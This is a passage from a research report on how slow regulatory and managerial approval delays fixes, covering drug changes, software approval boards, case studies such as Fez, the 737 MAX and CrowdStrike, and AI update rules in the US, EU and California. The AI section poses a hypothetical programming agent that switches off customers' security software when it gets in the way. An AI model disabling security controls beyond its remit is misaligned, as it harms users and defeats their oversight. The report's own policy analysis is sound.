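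The experts named long, unpredictable waits as one of the two main causes of delay, both in these nine countries and in the other 19. Sorting changes by risk had evidently not solved the problem. The other main cause they named was extra local requirements in the nine countries and regulators' limited staff in the 19.

In one of the survey's examples, which resembles a fix, a company tightens a specification, holding its drug to a narrower quality limit than before. The European and World Health Organization guidelines that Deavin and colleagues used as a benchmark let the company make this change and then inform the regulator. Only three of the 28 countries matched the benchmark. Most had a stricter procedure, and the wait was generally longer.

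Deavin and colleagues did not ask about changes that companies had abandoned, so the surveys don't show whether these have become more or less common. They do suggest that companies still complain about waiting. Schmitt (2025), in *ICH Q12 and Post-Approval Changes*, cites the Deavin survey and likewise concludes that regulators still need to make reviews shorter and more predictable.

### Approval boards in software

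Many companies require their software teams to get approval from a senior manager or a committee from outside the team before releasing a significant change. Surveys of these teams cover failures as well as delays, so they offer some evidence about what the approval achieves.

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* analyzed more than 9,200 responses from technical staff. DevOps is a movement that brings together the people who write software and those who run it, and favors small, frequent releases. Teams that needed outside approval released changes more slowly than other teams and recovered from failures no faster. Outside approval had a "negligible effect on reducing failed changes".

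The research group DORA examined the question again in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a survey with almost 1,000 respondents. DORA sorted respondents into four groups using their answers about how often they released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes caused problems. The lowest-performing group typically released software between once a month and once every six months.

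Respondents whose organizations required approval from an outside board or senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. Its data also supported the hypothesis that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which fail more often. The release-interval model predicts this bundling of changes when approval adds to the effort each release takes.

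Respondents who knew the steps for getting a change approved, and were confident of getting through them in a timely way, were also 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. A predictable process may therefore help even where approval is still required.

The link between needing approval and slow releases holds partly by definition, because DORA measured the time from when an engineer commits a change to when it is running for users, which includes any wait for approval.

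The finding about failures is weaker than it looks because DORA recorded failure rates in broad bands, with the best band covering 0% to 15%. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later examined more than a million software changes that financial firms made in 2019. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, these led to about 13,800 incidents, or roughly 1.4 for every 100 changes. If approval boards halved that rate, every team would stay in DORA's best band and the survey would not show the improvement.

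DORA recruited respondents through email lists and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that its sample probably leans toward organizations familiar with DevOps, whose supporters tend to dislike approval boards. DORA gives a 3% margin of error, which would apply to a random sample, but this sample was not random.

### Approval and urgent repairs

Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* also surveyed more than 2,400 respondents about how their companies approve changes. Companies that relied heavily on traditional approval, such as committees and several levels of management, were nine times more likely to have a very inefficient process. But Puppet counted a process as more efficient if it required only one approval and had a mandatory wait of less than two weeks, so a company with several layers of approval would score badly whether or not the extra layers were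 useful.

Puppet's figures on urgent repairs are more informative. Puppet grouped companies by how much they relied on traditional approval and on automated testing and release. It then reported how companies with advanced DevOps practices performed in three of those groups.

| Type of company | Releases on demand | Delivers a change within a day | Fixes critical security flaws within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
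| Heavy approval, high automation | 8% | 14% | 75% |
| Heavy approval, low automation | 35% | 28% | 53% |
| Light approval, high automation | 45% | 38% | 60% |

Companies with heavy approval and high automation rarely released on demand, yet they were the most likely to fix a critical security flaw within a day. Perhaps they had a separate route for emergencies. They may also have ignored the rules, because respondents from this type of company said teams regularly bypassed approval and approvers often approved changes with little scrutiny. The three rows together cover at most about 400 responses, so the differences between them are uncertain.

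### Fragile systems may attract more approval

DORA's guidance page *Streamlining change approval* warns that organizations often respond to software failures by adding approvals, and argues that this makes matters worse. But this response also makes DORA's own survey hard to interpret, since repeated failures may be why a company introduced an approval board.

Suppose a fragile system fails after 20% of changes without an approval board and 10% with one, while a sturdy system fails after 10% without a board. If only firms with fragile systems set up boards, all the firms would report a 10% failure rate. A survey taken at one moment would show no benefit from the boards, even though they had halved failures at the firms that had them.

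The FCA's review found that changes succeeded more often at firms with less legacy technology and at firms that made smaller, more frequent releases, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Old systems can make releases both riskier and harder to divide, so it is hard to tell how much release size matters by itself. DORA similarly found that organizations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones, and it attributed this to both heavy approval processes and tightly connected software.

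Boards may also do little to reduce failures because they don't check much. In the FCA's sample, they approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and boards at some firms had not rejected any, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). A board that approves everything adds delay without much scrutiny, so its record is weak evidence of what a careful reviewer with time to run tests could find.

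### What an independent survey would have to ask

An independent survey would start from a full list of companies that hold approvals rather than from volunteers with complaints. It would take one answer per company, as *Reliance into Action* did when it collected anonymous responses from 42 drug companies in 2023. It would also follow up with companies that didn't reply, since those with few problems may be the least interested in replying.

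Who asks the questions also matters, because companies have reason to emphasize burdens to a trade association and competence to a regulator. Most firms told the FCA that they were confident in their ability to assess and approve major changes, but Osborne Clarke noted that the regulator's other findings did not support that confidence. Even a neutral sponsor can word a survey in a way that invites complaints. The stated purpose of PQRI's *Regulatory Challenges for Post-approval Changes of Nasal Suspension/Solution Products* (2024), a questionnaire from a research body whose members include FDA, is to understand the "challenges" of making changes.

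For every change a company seriously considered over, say, two years, the central question would be whether the company released it promptly, released it late, bundled it with others or dropped it. The answers would supply the missing denominator for the 87%. They would also directly separate lost work from delayed work, which Leyden could only attempt with app release histories.

The company would then say what each change was for and what benefit it had expected, preferably from documents written before it decided. A dropped fix for a known flaw should not count the same as a dropped cost saving. To isolate review latency, the survey could ask whether the company would have gone ahead if approval had taken a day with the same paperwork, and whether it would have done so if filing had been free with the same wait. Answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable, but these would at least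 separate the effect of the wait from that of the per-release cost.

Asking about bad changes that review prevented would be just as important. Companies might report how often they found a fault while preparing a filing, or dropped a change because they doubted it would pass. Software teams would need to report failure rates from before and after a board was set up, much more precisely than in 15-point bands.

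Finally, someone would have to check a sample of the answers against internal records. The FCA's review is the closest model because it combined data on a million changes with workshops and a confidential questionnaire for company boards. But the FCA had a regulator's legal authority, and academic researchers would probably have to promise companies strict secrecy to see comparable files.

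## Case reports of known flaws left unfixed while approval was needed

A case report follows one flaw from discovery to repair, so unlike most surveys it can sometimes show which fix a company dropped and why. Companies have an obvious motive to say that they wanted to fix a flaw and the approval process stopped them, and a case report can also test that explanation.

### Fez and the price of a second patch

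The small studio Polytron released the puzzle game Fez for Microsoft's Xbox 360 in April 2012. The game had bugs that made it crash and corrupted players' saved progress (Rose, 2012). Microsoft had to certify any patch before players could download it.

Polytron submitted its first *Fez* patch on May 17. Microsoft began testing it on May 21 and rejected it on May 25 because of two critical issues, according to the studio's account in Gameranx's *Fez update delayed for 2 weeks*. The studio quickly fixed one. The other was a random crash that its programmer could not reproduce, and the patch was stuck for weeks while Polytron tried to get Microsoft to overlook the crash.

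The patch came out in June and fixed many of the original problems, but it corrupted some players' saved games. Microsoft's testers had caught two serious faults in the patch but missed this one. Polytron withdrew the patch, then re-released it in July without fixing the bug. The studio said that the bug affected less than 1% of players and that Microsoft would charge "tens of thousands of dollars" to certify another version, as quoted in Shacknews' *Fez re-releasing buggy patch due to cert costs*.

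The size of the fee is uncertain. Engadget's *Microsoft responds to Polytron's Fez patch claims* (2012) gives Polytron's figure as $10,000, while Techdirt's *Charging $40,000 To Issue A Patch Makes Games 'Better,' Microsoft?* puts it at $40,000 and adds that the first patch was free. Microsoft would not disclose the price. It said it had offered to work with Polytron's investor, Trapdoor, to make sure the cost "wasn't a blocking issue" (Hilliard, 2012, *Microsoft Issues Statement Regarding Fez Patch Issues*). Without knowing what Microsoft offered, we can't say whether Polytron turned down a free patch or a small discount.

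A studio might understandably refuse to pay. If a game has 100,000 players and a bug affects 1% of them, a $40,000 fee comes to $40 per affected player, which is more than most small downloadable games cost. In July, Polytron also had to choose between the original game, with all its bugs, and a patch that was better for nearly everyone.

What makes the case useful is that the fee later disappeared. Microsoft stopped charging for updates in April 2013, but Polytron learned this only around the start of July. On July 4 its founder, Phil Fish, announced that Fez would get its fix after all, in "a couple of months", Kotaku Australia reported. The flaw was the same and the patch presumably still had to pass certification, so the fee is the most likely reason for the change of heart, as the forgone-fix threshold would predict. (Announcing a patch is cheaper than releasing one, of course, and Fish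 had also had a year of bad publicity.)

The wait for approval seems to have mattered much less than the fee. Microsoft took eight days to reject the first patch, and Polytron never submitted the second. Polytron claimed that on Steam, a rival store for computer games, it would have fixed Fez two weeks after release at no cost. But Steam would have removed both the fee and Microsoft's certification, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

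### A dead alert on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, one sensor has probably failed, and an alert should appear on the pilots' display. The alert was standard on every plane, but it did not work on more than 80% of them because the software showed it only on planes with a dial that airlines had to buy separately.

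An earlier repair had caused the flaw, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. In 2015 Boeing asked its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, to fix a different fault that could make the alert appear when a sensor was giving no valid data. Collins changed the software to check that the dial was on display before showing the alert. This fixed that fault but also disabled the alert on every plane without the dial. Boeing accepted the change after testing it and confirming that the first fault was gone.

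Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the plane. Its engineers decided that the missing alert did not make the plane unsafe. In September the company put off the repair until 2020, bundling it with new display software it expected to release that year with a larger model, the MAX 10. A Boeing employee whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorized to do certification work for the agency agreed to the delay. In a later statement, quoted by Aviation Today (2019), Boeing said it had considered the situation acceptable until the "next planned display system software update".

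Events the following year put an upper limit on how much of the delay was due to approval. In October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor caused a separate flight-control system to push the plane's nose down. Boeing then decided not to wait until 2020. It sent Collins new requirements on November 14, and the FAA certified the corrected software on February 25, 2019. The process took 103 days, including the time Collins needed to write and test the software, compared with the nearly three-year delay Boeing had planned. A routine request might have moved more slowly than one made after a crash, but it is unlikely to have taken ten times as long.

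Boeing's other decisions suggest that it did not think the alert was very important. It drafted a notice telling airlines that the alert didn't work but never sent it, even though doing so required no new software. It also kept delivering planes with the flaw, about 200 by the time of the crash. In the statement reprinted by ASDNews (2019), Boeing describes discussing the alert with the FAA only after the accident.

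In the release-interval model, that alone could explain a long delay. The per-release cost probably contributed too, since certifying new display software and installing it across a fleet can't be cheap, but the committee's account doesn't include a figure.

Like Boeing, an FAA review board misjudged the alert, concluding in February 2019 that its absence was not an unsafe condition. But Indonesian investigators found that the missing alert had left the Lion Air crew less aware of what was happening. FAA rules also required the alert to work on every plane, whether or not its absence was unsafe, because it was part of the design the agency had approved. That requirement gave Boeing a reason to fix the flaw sooner, but nobody enforced it.

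### Voting machines and old versions of Windows

US election offices use ordinary Windows computers to design ballots, program voting machines and add up votes. The US Election Assistance Commission certifies complete systems, including the version of Windows they run on. Certification is voluntary under federal law, but some states require it.

In July 2019 the Associated Press found that the vast majority of the 10,000 U.S. election jurisdictions used Windows 7 or an older operating system. Microsoft was due to stop issuing free security patches for Windows 7 in January 2020, at the start of a presidential election year. The AP's article, which SecurityWeek published as *New Election Systems Use Vulnerable Software*, reported that getting a system certified on a newer version often took at least a year and cost six figures.

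Patches for the old version were also slow to arrive. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, wrote in its *Written Comment for Election Security Forum* (2019) that certification had delayed critical security updates to election systems by months or years. Since 2009 the commission had refused to treat any software change as minor, so vendors could not use its simpler procedure for small changes. CDT thought the reasoning behind this rule was sound, since a change that looks harmless can have unintended effects. But the rule gave vendors a strong incentive to avoid updating at all. CDT did not list the delayed patches or say how long each took, so its claim is hard to check.

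Certification alone can't explain the old software. Windows 10 had been available since 2015, and Microsoft had announced years in advance that support for Windows 7 would end. Yet in early 2019 the largest vendor, ES&S, completed a certification for a system running Windows 7, which had less than a year of free support left. Dominion, one of its two main competitors, faced the same certification process but had newer systems that the deadline did not affect. Vendors also had thin profit margins, and many of their customers had little money for upgrades.

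In November 2019, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission changed its rule to require less testing for minor software changes. Under *Software De Minimis Changes* (2019), a change can count as minor if it affects one discrete component, does not change how votes are counted, and needs less than about 100 hours of laboratory review. A laboratory must still endorse the change and the commission must approve it in writing before the vendor can use it.

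The new route can be fast. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *CBG-CV25-9* (2026) records one minor change, for which the vendor Clear Ballot submitted its request on August 20, 2026 and received approval the next day. The change switched on a sensor already inside the machines, in time for the November election. One record is weak evidence of typical waits, and the laboratory may have done much of its work before the official submission. The record also shows that the route, unlike Apple's rule for bug fixes, is open to new features if they are small enough.

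The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0* also includes an emergency route. Shortly before an election, a vendor can request a waiver to make a change without completing the usual tests. If the commission approves, it answers within five business days. The waiver expires 60 days after the election, and the change must then go through normal testing. But the vendor has to show that officials cannot use the system without the change. A machine with a security hole can usually still count votes, so an ordinary security patch might not qualify.

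The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *VVSG Lifecycle Policy* also lets vendors submit security updates for systems certified to earlier standards, but it doesn't require anyone to make or install them. Until recently, the commission had no formal process for retiring a certificate. Its *End-of-Life Certification Review and Recission Policy* (2026) introduced one, but it applies only when the manufacturer has stopped supporting a system and nobody uses it in federal elections anymore, so an unsupported machine that is still used in those elections can keep its certificate. The commission has separately begun reviewing equipment that runs outdated commercial software for "potential decommissioning", according to Free Speech For People's *Is a Key Federal Elections Panel Doing Trump's Bidding on Voting Machines?*, a critical article by a campaign group.

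### When the fix has approval and nobody installs it

Flaws in Georgia's voting machines remained unfixed long after the approval process was over. Security researchers described the vulnerabilities in a report filed under seal in a court case on July 1, 2021. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed them in June 2022, and the manufacturer, Dominion, then wrote updated software, according to Princeton CITP.

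By 2023 the Election Assistance Commission had certified the new version. Georgia decided not to install it until after the November 2024 presidential election, which the researchers said would give attackers another 18 months. Dominion had therefore written the update and gotten it certified within about a year of the federal advisory, and Georgia planned to leave it unused for longer than that.

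The state had reasons to wait. The Georgia Secretary of State said that no jurisdiction had yet used the new version in an election and that the state would need to update nearly 45,000 pieces of equipment. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the federal review had also found that standard security practices, which most election offices already followed, could address the vulnerabilities. The state may have been right, since a failed update during a presidential election would also be a disaster. Either way, faster certification would have done little to get the fix to voters sooner.

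If the certified version had been ready a year earlier, Georgia could have tried it in the 2022 elections and perhaps installed it everywhere before 2024. When customers can update only between elections, a delay of a few months may set them back a whole election cycle.

### Certified or patched: the FIPS 140 problem

A similar problem can affect anyone who sells encryption software to the US government. Federal agencies must protect sensitive data with cryptographic modules (the parts of a product that do the encrypting) that have passed tests under the FIPS 140 standard. An independent laboratory tests the module and sends its report to a validation program run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which reviews the report and issues a certificate.

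The certificate covers a particular version of the module. If a vendor fixes a security flaw in the module, the certificate does not cover the fixed version until the program has processed it. The vendor can still release the patch to everyone else, but an agency that must use validated encryption may have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a fixed one without a certificate.

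The developers of the Go programming language release new modules without waiting for approval. In a 2026 progress update, Geomys, the company that maintains Go's cryptographic module, reported that version 1.26.0 had shipped and users could select it. The company had finished its functional tests but could not submit the module for review until the module's source of random numbers received a separate certificate. Two approvals in a row can take much longer than either alone, and a vendor's measured review latency would not include the wait for the first.

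These changes were mostly improvements and new algorithms, not repairs to a dangerous flaw. The case shows that customers can end up with different versions depending on whether they need a certificate, but not that any agency was attacked because it had to keep an old version.

Keyfactor, a company that sells security products, estimates on its page *FIPS 140-3* that getting a certificate under the current version of the standard takes 18 to 30 months, including preparation, laboratory tests and NIST's review. This estimate is for full validation, and a small repair to an already certified module may take less time. Keyfactor says that after September 21, 2026, vendors without an active certificate under the current version would effectively be unable to make new federal sales.

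NIST publishes a list of the modules in its review process, which gives a rough idea of the queue. The list had 244 entries on July 24, 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and 217 on August 10, according to a later sec-certs snapshot. The drop of 27 in 17 days is only weak evidence of progress, because some modules could have left the list without a certificate and two snapshots are too few to establish a trend.

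The vendor or laboratory may also be responsible for much of a module's time on the list. NIST's *Modules in Process List* explains that the laboratory must pay a fee before review can start, and that the program assigns reports as staff become available. Either side may then have to respond to comments. In the July snapshot, one of Amazon's modules was waiting for the laboratory to answer comments, and by August it was waiting for NIST's program. Adding reviewers would shorten only some of these stages.

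NIST's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) began accepting modules under the current standard in 2022, but only 19 had completed validation by the time it responded to complaints about the backlog, according to *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* by the consultancy Corsec. The program offered "interim validations" as a temporary remedy. As first announced, these were only for modules submitted before January 1, 2024, regardless of urgency, so even a serious security fix submitted in 2025 would not have qualified.

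More recent reports are somewhat more positive. Archer (2026), writing in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* for a company with a module in the queue, describes significant progress on the backlog over the previous year. NIST is also working to automate parts of the process, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026*. Both companies depend on good relations with the program, but they would also benefit from publicly pressing it to go faster.

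Vendors can limit the problem by keeping the certified module small. They can then patch the rest of the product freely, since a flaw outside the module doesn't affect the certificate.

### Security patches that the FDA didn't need to see

A company can also leave a flaw unfixed because it misunderstands the rules. Hospitals and security specialists have often complained that medical device makers refuse to install security patches on the grounds that the FDA would have to review them first, even though the agency usually does not need to.

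This is the least well documented of the cases. The complaint usually lacks a named device, the date when the maker learned of the flaw, and anything from the maker's files. We can't tell how many companies believed they needed approval and how many used it as an excuse to avoid the expense of testing a patch and installing it in hundreds of hospitals, which they would face with or without a regulator.

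A device maker could understandably make the mistake of thinking that a security patch needs a new FDA filing. The FDA's 2017 guidance, which does not bind the agency, says only that a purely cybersecurity change is "not likely" to require one "in many cases." The maker also has to check whether the patch affects anything else, since an operating system upgrade, for example, can have unexpected effects on other software in the device. If the patch does affect something else, the maker must work through the rest of the FDA's questions and may conclude that it has to file after all. The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted "major" and "significant" differently.

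If a company wrongly believes it needs approval and decides not to bother, the actual speed of review doesn't affect the outcome. Cutting review from five months to one would help only if the company heard about the cut and found a month acceptable. A clear statement that no review is necessary would work better and cost almost nothing. Researchers could gauge how common the mistake was by checking whether makers released security patches sooner after the 2017 guidance. If they didn't, cost or indifference was probably the bigger obstacle.

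### CrowdStrike and the file that needed no certificate

CrowdStrike's product changed quickly, with terrible results, whereas the products in the cases so far changed too slowly. The company sells software, which it calls the sensor, that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike puts every new release of the Windows sensor through a Microsoft certification program.

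Attackers invent new methods all the time, so CrowdStrike sends out small "channel files" that tell its existing sensor what to look for. This way it doesn't have to release a new sensor for each method. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the contents as "configuration data" and stresses that they are not code or a kernel driver. The company can send the files without getting the sensor certified again.

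Microsoft's program tests each sensor with the latest channel files at the time. CrowdStrike can replace those files the next day without another review, which changes how the certified sensor behaves even though the sensor itself is the same.

The crash stemmed from a miscount in a sensor that CrowdStrike released in February 2024. The sensor could detect attacks involving a Windows feature that programs use to communicate with each other. Its specification let each detection rule examine 21 pieces of information, but its code supplied only 20. This caused no trouble for months because every rule CrowdStrike sent out accepted any value for the 21st, so the sensor never had to check it.

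On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a new version of a file with a rule that required a particular value in the 21st position of a list. The sensor's list was shorter than that, so the sensor read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checking program had passed the file because it, too, was written as if the sensor would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike's faulty update was live for 78 minutes. In that time it crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those it had already crashed. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the Windows sensors to be back online.

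The lack of review was only part of the cause. The miscount was in the sensor, which had been through both CrowdStrike's tests and Microsoft's certification. Certifying the sensor more slowly would not have helped unless someone had thought to test a rule that used the 21st value.

However, even a very short test of the July file on real computers would probably have exposed the fault, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it the relevant kind of notification. The flaw in the Sprint Fidelis heart lead, by contrast, took years to become obvious. CrowdStrike released the file to its customers without first trying it on a small group. It has since added tests for every new rule and a staged rollout, in which a file goes to a few machines first and reaches more only if they keep working. Customers can also choose when to receive the files. These checks might delay an update by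 hours or days, whereas certifying every file could leave customers unprotected against a new attack for much longer.

The CrowdStrike case shows how an unreviewed update channel works, but it is weaker evidence that slow review leads companies to create one. CrowdStrike says that channel files let it respond to new threats at "operational speed", but it doesn't complain about Microsoft's certification program. It would probably want a similar system even if certification were instant, since changing a list of patterns is less work than releasing a new driver.

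If changing the certified part of a product takes weeks and changing a data file takes minutes, engineers have a good reason to let files control as much of the product's behavior as possible, and that reason gets stronger as the wait gets longer. A regulator that slows down review may therefore examine a smaller share of what matters, while changes to data files get whatever checks the company chooses.

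### What a handful of cases can establish

For three of the flaws there are dates that allow a rough comparison between the time approval took and the time the flaw stayed.

| Flaw | Maker knew by | Time approval took | Time the flaw stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted saves in Fez | July 2012 | Never requested (first patch rejected after 8 days) | At least a year |
| 737 MAX alert | August 2017 | At most 103 days, including programming | 18 months until certification of the fix; nearly three years planned |
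| Georgia's voting machines | June 2022 | About a year at most, including programming | Past November 2024, as planned |

Polytron left its flaw unfixed mainly because it objected to a fee, Boeing because it thought the repair could wait for a scheduled update, and Georgia because it did not want to replace its software before a major election. The wait for a decision was not the main cause of delay in any of these cases. But a review that would be short can still deter a firm that expects a long one or knows that a rejection would mean weeks of extra work.

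One well-documented case is enough to establish that something can happen, and more examples of the same kind would add little. Fez is good evidence that a per-release fee can stop a company from repairing a known flaw, because the company changed its plans when the fee was removed. The 737 MAX shows that a large manufacturer may delay a repair for years after diagnosing the flaw, in order to bundle it with other work.

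These cases don't establish how often known flaws go unfixed while a fix needs approval. Journalists wrote about Fez because its developer complained in public, and congressional investigators obtained Boeing's internal documents because two planes had crashed. Journalists rarely write about a patch that passes certification in a week, but a company that quietly drops a fix and has no accident will probably never appear in a case report either. The published cases could therefore make the problem look more or less common than it is.

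Measuring how often this happens would require a list of flaws that someone compiled without knowing how each case turned out. For voting machines, a researcher could take every vulnerability CISA has published and record when the vendor had a fix, applied for approval and got an answer, and when election offices installed the new version. The vendors and the commission already have most of those dates.

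## Which AI model updates current rules send to review

The rules for frontier AI models focus on first releases and are vague about when a changed model counts as new, so a company that retrains a model often can't tell whether it needs a new review. Medical device makers can usually work out from the FDA's guidance whether a changed product needs a new clearance.

Suppose customers of a lab's AI programming agent find that it sometimes switches off their security software when the software gets in its way. The lab retrains the model for two weeks to remove this behavior. The retrained version leaves security software alone, and its score on a coding test rises from 70% to 72%. The lab would like to move all its customers to the new version immediately.

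### The US order of June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Donald Trump's order of June 2, told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", the organizations that get early access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities and a threshold that officials set as part of the same process.

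The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer if those partners then have exclusive access for a while. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by a lobbying firm. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version. For the retrained model, two weeks of work plus a full 30-day review would take more than six weeks, and a 90-day review would have brought the total to about 15 weeks.

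The order bars the government from using its framework section as authority to require a license. But ten days later, the government used another power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw two models that were already available. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The group is a liberal think tank that often criticizes the administration, but a lab deciding whether to submit an update still has good reason to consider what happened to Anthropic.

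The order doesn't address later versions of a model. A retrained version could count as a "model under development" while the lab is working on it. If the test is only whether a model's cyber skills exceed a threshold, every new version of a model above the threshold also meets the test, so the security fix qualifies for review even if the model's coding skill doesn't change. On a narrower reading, the government examines each model once, and the fix needs no review.

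The small gain in coding matters most for a model just below the threshold. Programming skill helps with hacking, so an update meant to make the model safer could also make it a covered frontier model. Because the threshold is classified, the lab might not anticipate this, although the order lets developers ask for a determination and lets officials share their assessments.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

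Officials finished the framework by their August deadline and went through it with leading AI companies at the White House on August 4, but they have not published it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not.

In October the government nonetheless cited national security when it refused to release the framework to Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of withheld records, which includes a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". In another 28 records, mostly emails, officials told AI labs which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. The latest is dated September 17, so officials were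 evidently using the process, but the list doesn't show whether any of the models were updates.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people who attended the August meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best available, a model could drop out of coverage as competitors overtake it. A developer might then release a fix for last year's model immediately but have to wait for review before releasing the same fix for its newest one.

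Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the reviewed model more like the one customers will get, but it means that reviewers find flaws when the lab has nearly finished. Nobody outside the process knows whether fixing a flaw would restart the 30 days.

Axios reported that employees would have limited access to the model during the review, and that it would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that these limits apply to the lab's own staff. If so, engineers might struggle to test the next fix while the current one is under review. That would push the lab toward working on one submission at a time, and so toward bundling fixes.

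Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt, although officials told companies they might extend the framework to these models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. For now, a lab that publishes its weights can release a retrained version without federal review. A lab that keeps its weights private may have to wait, even though only that lab can undo a bad update.

On August 3, 2026, five U.S. senators asked the administration how it would distinguish between isolated jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), vulnerabilities a developer can fix, and capabilities that pose an unacceptable risk. They also asked what legal authority it relied on when it told a developer to modify a model. Both questions matter for fixes. It would be odd for the government to request a change and then make the lab wait another month to release it, but no public rule prevents that.

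The public can't tell whether a retrained version needs its own determination, whether it gets its own review period, or whether fixes have a faster route. The seven-page framework may settle all of this, or officials may decide case by case.

### EU rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet these duties. Developers must meet them even if they don't sign the code, which is voluntary, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

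Under the Commission's guidelines, anything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts is part of that model's lifecycle. The retrained version in the example is therefore legally the same model, but the lab may still have to assess it again.

Before a model first goes on sale, its developer must carry out a full assessment. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests, which can be automatic, at trigger points it chooses. These points might depend on elapsed time, the amount of training, or a change in who can use the model. A worrying result can lead to a deeper assessment.

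Under Measure 7.6 of the code, a developer must update a released model's safety report if it has reason to think something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Further training that materially changes the model's capabilities is one example. When the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the full assessment and the new report before releasing the changed model. It then has five business days to give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

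The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report first, so there is no review latency in the strict sense. The lab waits only for its own staff and any outside evaluators it needs. It can also reuse the parts of its earlier assessment that still apply, so a small fix should take much less work to assess than a new model.

The security fix probably wouldn't trigger this, because removing a dangerous behavior strengthens the case for the model's safety and two points on a coding test is a small gain. But two points might be material if the lab's earlier report had argued that the model was just short of being useful for serious cyberattacks. The lab would have to make that judgment first.

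Even without a material change, a developer must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the report if the model hasn't changed since the last one, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. This requirement limits cumulative drift, since many changes that are each too small to be material will reach the regulator together twice a year.

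The code sets lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the code, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small versions of a model at once. If the company shows that the largest is safe and uses similar safeguards on the others, it has little more to do for them. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these models can also skip evaluation by independent evaluators, and whether a model counts as similarly safe depends partly on whether its benchmark scores are comparable.

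Using this path for the fix, with the old version as the reference, presents two difficulties. The reference model has to be safe, and the old version was switching off security software. The retrained version also scores higher on coding, so a strict evaluator might refuse to call the two comparable. A version with the same fix and no coding gain would qualify more easily. The rule makes sense as a guard against rising capabilities, but it could discourage a lab from combining a safety fix with even a minor improvement.

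Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took three months to train, two weeks on the same chips would use about 16% of that computing power, well under the limit.

The AI Act uses a separate term, "substantial modification," for changes to high-risk systems, such as some medical software, that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alter its purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the developer of an underlying model can retrain it and change how a medical product behaves without the hospital doing anything. The product's seller may therefore prefer to stay on the old version of the model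 until it has checked the new one. A lab could release a security fix in a day and still have customers using the flawed model months later.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

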